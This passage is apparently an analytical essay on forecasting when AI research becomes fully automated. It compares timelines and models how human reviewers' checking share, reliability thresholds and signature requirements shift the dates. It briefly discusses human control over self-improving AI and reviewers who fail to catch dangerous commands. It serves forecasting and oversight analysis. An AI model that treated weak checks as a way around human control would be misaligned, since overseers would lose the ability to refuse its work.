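In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger Zvi puts the chance of this milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. However, he describes it as superintelligence that can fully automate AI research, which is more demanding than a choice between two losses, so his disagreement with the group may be smaller than the gap between their forecasts.

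METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a higher threshold. If people may do only the remaining 1% of the work, a lab whose checkers do more than that hasn't reached the threshold.

| Forecast | What must be true | Do indispensable checkers delay it? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI than only the best people | No | Likely 2027 |
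| Automated AI researcher, OpenAI | AI does research under human supervision | No | Target of March 2028 |
| Adequacy, Cotra | AI alone makes some progress | No | About 2028 |
| "No-human-involved" research, Clark | AI could plausibly build its successor | Only if it couldn't do so without them | 60% or more by end of 2028 |
| Automated coder, AI Futures Project | A company would rather lose its engineers than its AI | No | Mid-2028 or mid-2030, as of April |
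| Full automation, Cotra | Firing the technical staff slows progress by less than 25% | Yes, if losing them costs 25% or more | About 2030 to 2031 |
| 99% automation, METR | AI does nearly all of the research | Yes, if checking is more than 1% of it | About 2032 |

The latest forecast dates are for milestones that would be delayed if human checkers were indispensable. This is partly because those milestones are harder to reach, but also because the forecasts come from different people at different times. Cotra expected parity around 2030, while Lifland and his colleagues expect a similar milestone in 2027, and agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle that disagreement.

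### Reliability without a checker

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to a lab whose checkers can pick out the successes. Without checkers, the lab would build on the failures too, so it would want a higher success rate, say 80%. METR's time horizons for Claude Mythos Preview show how far apart these standards are. The model completes tasks of at least 16 hours with 50% success, but with 80% success it manages only about 3.1 hours. A lab with 16-hour tasks and no checkers would have to wait until the 80% horizon also reached 16 hours:

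doublings needed = log₂(16 / 3.1) ≈ 2.4

At one doubling every four months, that takes nine to ten months. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it gives the 50% figure only as a minimum. If the true figure were 24 hours, it would take about a year.

The calculation assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, cite similar doubling times of 7.5 and 7 months for 2019 to 2025. Growth may be slower on real work, though. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If the 80% horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, the wait would be about 19 months.

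A lab without checkers might also want more than 80% reliability. In Clark's example, a technique for making AI systems safe works 99.9% of the time. If each generation of AI builds the next, the chance that the technique never fails drops to about 61% after 500 generations.

If the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length, METR's two figures imply a factor of about 1.8, because the odds drop from 4:1 to 1:1 over 2.4 doublings. By that rule, 90% success on 16-hour tasks is about 15 months away, 95% about 20 months and 99% about 31 months.

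Under the same assumption, the quality of a check can be measured in months of agent progress. The agents' horizon doubles every four months, and each doubling multiplies their odds of success on a task of fixed length by 1.8. An approval from the lab's careful staff multiplies the odds that an output is sound by about 2.4, so the agents would need about 1.5 doublings, or six months, to produce work that good without the staff. Checks by the testers who let most dangerous commands through in Anthropic's study equal less than a month of progress, and signing without reading adds nothing. The estimate ignores the sound work that careful staff reject by mistake. It also assumes that the agents' mistakes become rarer, not just harder to find.

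Success rates may not follow such a smooth curve. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, mentions a METR rule of thumb that, of the tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. If somebody can recognise a success, the lab can have the model retry the middle third until it succeeds. Even with a perfect checker, this can't raise the total above about 67%. For the last third of the tasks, the lab needs people who can do the work, or a better model.

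Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in 2025 how long AI would take to learn to work without outside feedback. They imagined an AI system that could handle large software projects when people supplied clear instructions and tests, and asked how much more progress it would need to do the same work from a vague description and no tests. Measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace, Lifland's median was six, Jurkovic's was three, and two professional forecasters together gave about 18. Whoever writes the tests does part of a checker's job in advance, so this is close to estimating when the checker could leave. The answers are guesses, and Lifland's 80% range ran from less than a month to nearly four years.

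These delays, including six months for checking, are small next to the uncertainty about AI progress itself. METR points out in its note on the simpler model that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### Speed with a checker

Some people care less about who does the research than about how fast it goes, and might define the milestone as research that runs ten times as fast as before AI. By Amdahl's law, a lab where people review every project can't reach it if review took 10% or more of the original project time. If the review share, r, is smaller than that, the agents must do everything else s times as fast, where:

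s = (1 − r) / (0.1 − r)

With no review, tenfold agents are enough. As r approaches 10%, the required speed grows without limit.

Turning the speeds into dates requires a guess about how quickly agents speed up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when the automated coder will arrive, partly from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guess was that uplift minus one doubles every five months. The last column below applies the same pace to everything in a research project except the review.

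| Review share | Agent speed needed for a tenfold speedup | Delay compared with no review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 times | None |
| 2% | 12 times | 2 months |
| 5% | 19 times | 5 months |
| 8% | 46 times | 12 months |
| 9% | 91 times | 17 months |
| 10% or more | No speed is enough | The lab never gets there |

One more percentage point of review therefore delays the forecast date by about five months near the top of the range and by less than one month near the bottom. The lab can avoid the delay by checking only a sample. If review takes 20% of a project but people check one project in four, the average share is 5% and the lab needs 19-fold agents, but it accepts three quarters of its results unread.

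The automated coder milestone has a similar problem. In August, Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at twofold and guessed that the milestone corresponds to 20-fold. Uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive around May 2028. But if review took more than 5% of engineers' time before AI and people still do it at the old pace, coding can never become 20 times as fast.

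The AI Futures Project avoids this limit in its full model by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task, presumably including review. Halstead, one of the three forecasters, doubts that progress towards the automated coder will be so smooth and thinks it could stall on "epistemics and alignment", meaning roughly whether AI systems judge well and do what people want. People check AI's work for much the same reasons. Partly to allow for such unknowns, he puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%.

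### Signatures that never go away

A strict rule, which counts research as automated only when no human approves anything, can postpone the date indefinitely even if the technology is ready. Suppose a forecaster is certain that by 2030 AI will judge research as well as the best checkers, but sees a 60% chance that some law or company policy will always require a human signature. The probability that the strict milestone ever arrives is then 40%. Because this is below 50%, the forecast has no median date.

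Company policy could have this effect without any new law. OpenAI writes that whether and how to pursue full self-improvement must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices. If OpenAI takes this to mean that people must always approve its models, it could build the most capable research system in the world and never meet the strict definition.

Forecasters often set such obstacles aside. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible, without a government slowdown. Before that, its members hadn't agreed on whether to allow for one. Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 forecast also assumed no slowdown by governments or companies. These dates help in judging what AI could do, but they would be too early as predictions of when companies will stop asking for signatures.

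### The date worth watching

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR objected in its review that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, which could also lead to a catastrophe. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

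Anthropic's later speedup supports the objection. The company's pace nearly doubled even though Claude led only 26% of its research in August and none of the work was fully autonomous. A government waiting for human approval to end entirely would have seen no change in its indicator.

Cotra makes a related point about an even stricter milestone in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. She thinks AI that can sustain itself without any people is more likely than not within ten years. But she calls this a "pretty late milestone" and expects weaker ones to matter more for policy, such as how many people a given number of AI systems needs and how much expertise those people must have. The same questions apply to a lab's checkers. If keeping 1,000 weekly outputs sound takes 100 experts this year and five next year, the lab has become much less dependent on people, although the answer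 under a strict rule would be the same in both years.

The strict date is still the right one for anyone worried mainly about control, because that is when the last person with the power to refuse leaves.

### Wording that would settle the point

Forecast questions often avoid the need for human checkers by using automatically scored tests such as RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic treat a score of 1.5 as mastery and, following a 2025 forecasting survey, require that the AI cost no more than a person per task. Such a question is easy to resolve, but it can't show whether a lab needs people to judge results that no scoring rule covers.

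A question about checkers has to say who counts. One version could read:

The forecast question is "When will a leading AI company first be able to do its research without human research labor?" It resolves on the date when an independent evaluator with access to the company's internal records first reports that three conditions hold. First, AI systems have designed, coded, run and analysed the company's AI research for the past six months, though people may have set broad goals and budgets. Second, progress over the next year would be less than 25% slower if AI systems also took over accepting and rejecting results. Third, the evaluator's estimate draws on a trial in which the company let an AI reviewer alone decide on at least 500 randomly chosen results, and independent experts then re-examined the ones it accepted, along with those accepted from an equal number that people had checked.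 The question can still resolve if law or company policy requires a person's signature, or if a person's only role is to stop unsafe work. It is void if no evaluator has had the necessary access by the closing date.

Under this wording, careful checkers whose absence would slow progress enough to meet the 25% threshold count until an AI reviewer can replace them. People who sign without reading never count, even if the law requires their signatures. The threshold comes from Cotra's definition and is just as arbitrary here, so a platform could also ask the question at 10% and 50% and compare the median forecasts.

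The trial is as large as the ten-week audit in the hypothetical lab, which distinguished careful checkers from people who just signed off. It would probably miss a rare flaw that ruins an entire model, so the evaluator would still have to use judgement about condition 2. The last line of the question matters because companies may refuse access, and resolving the question as "not yet" in that case would treat secrecy as evidence that people are still needed.

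Because of METR's objection, a platform should also ask when an independent evaluator will first estimate that AI is making a leading company's progress at least five times as fast as it would otherwise be, regardless of who approves the work. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's progress were already as much as three times its historical rate, so a threshold of two or three might already have been crossed. This question doesn't require a rule about whether to count checkers, and it could resolve years before the original question.
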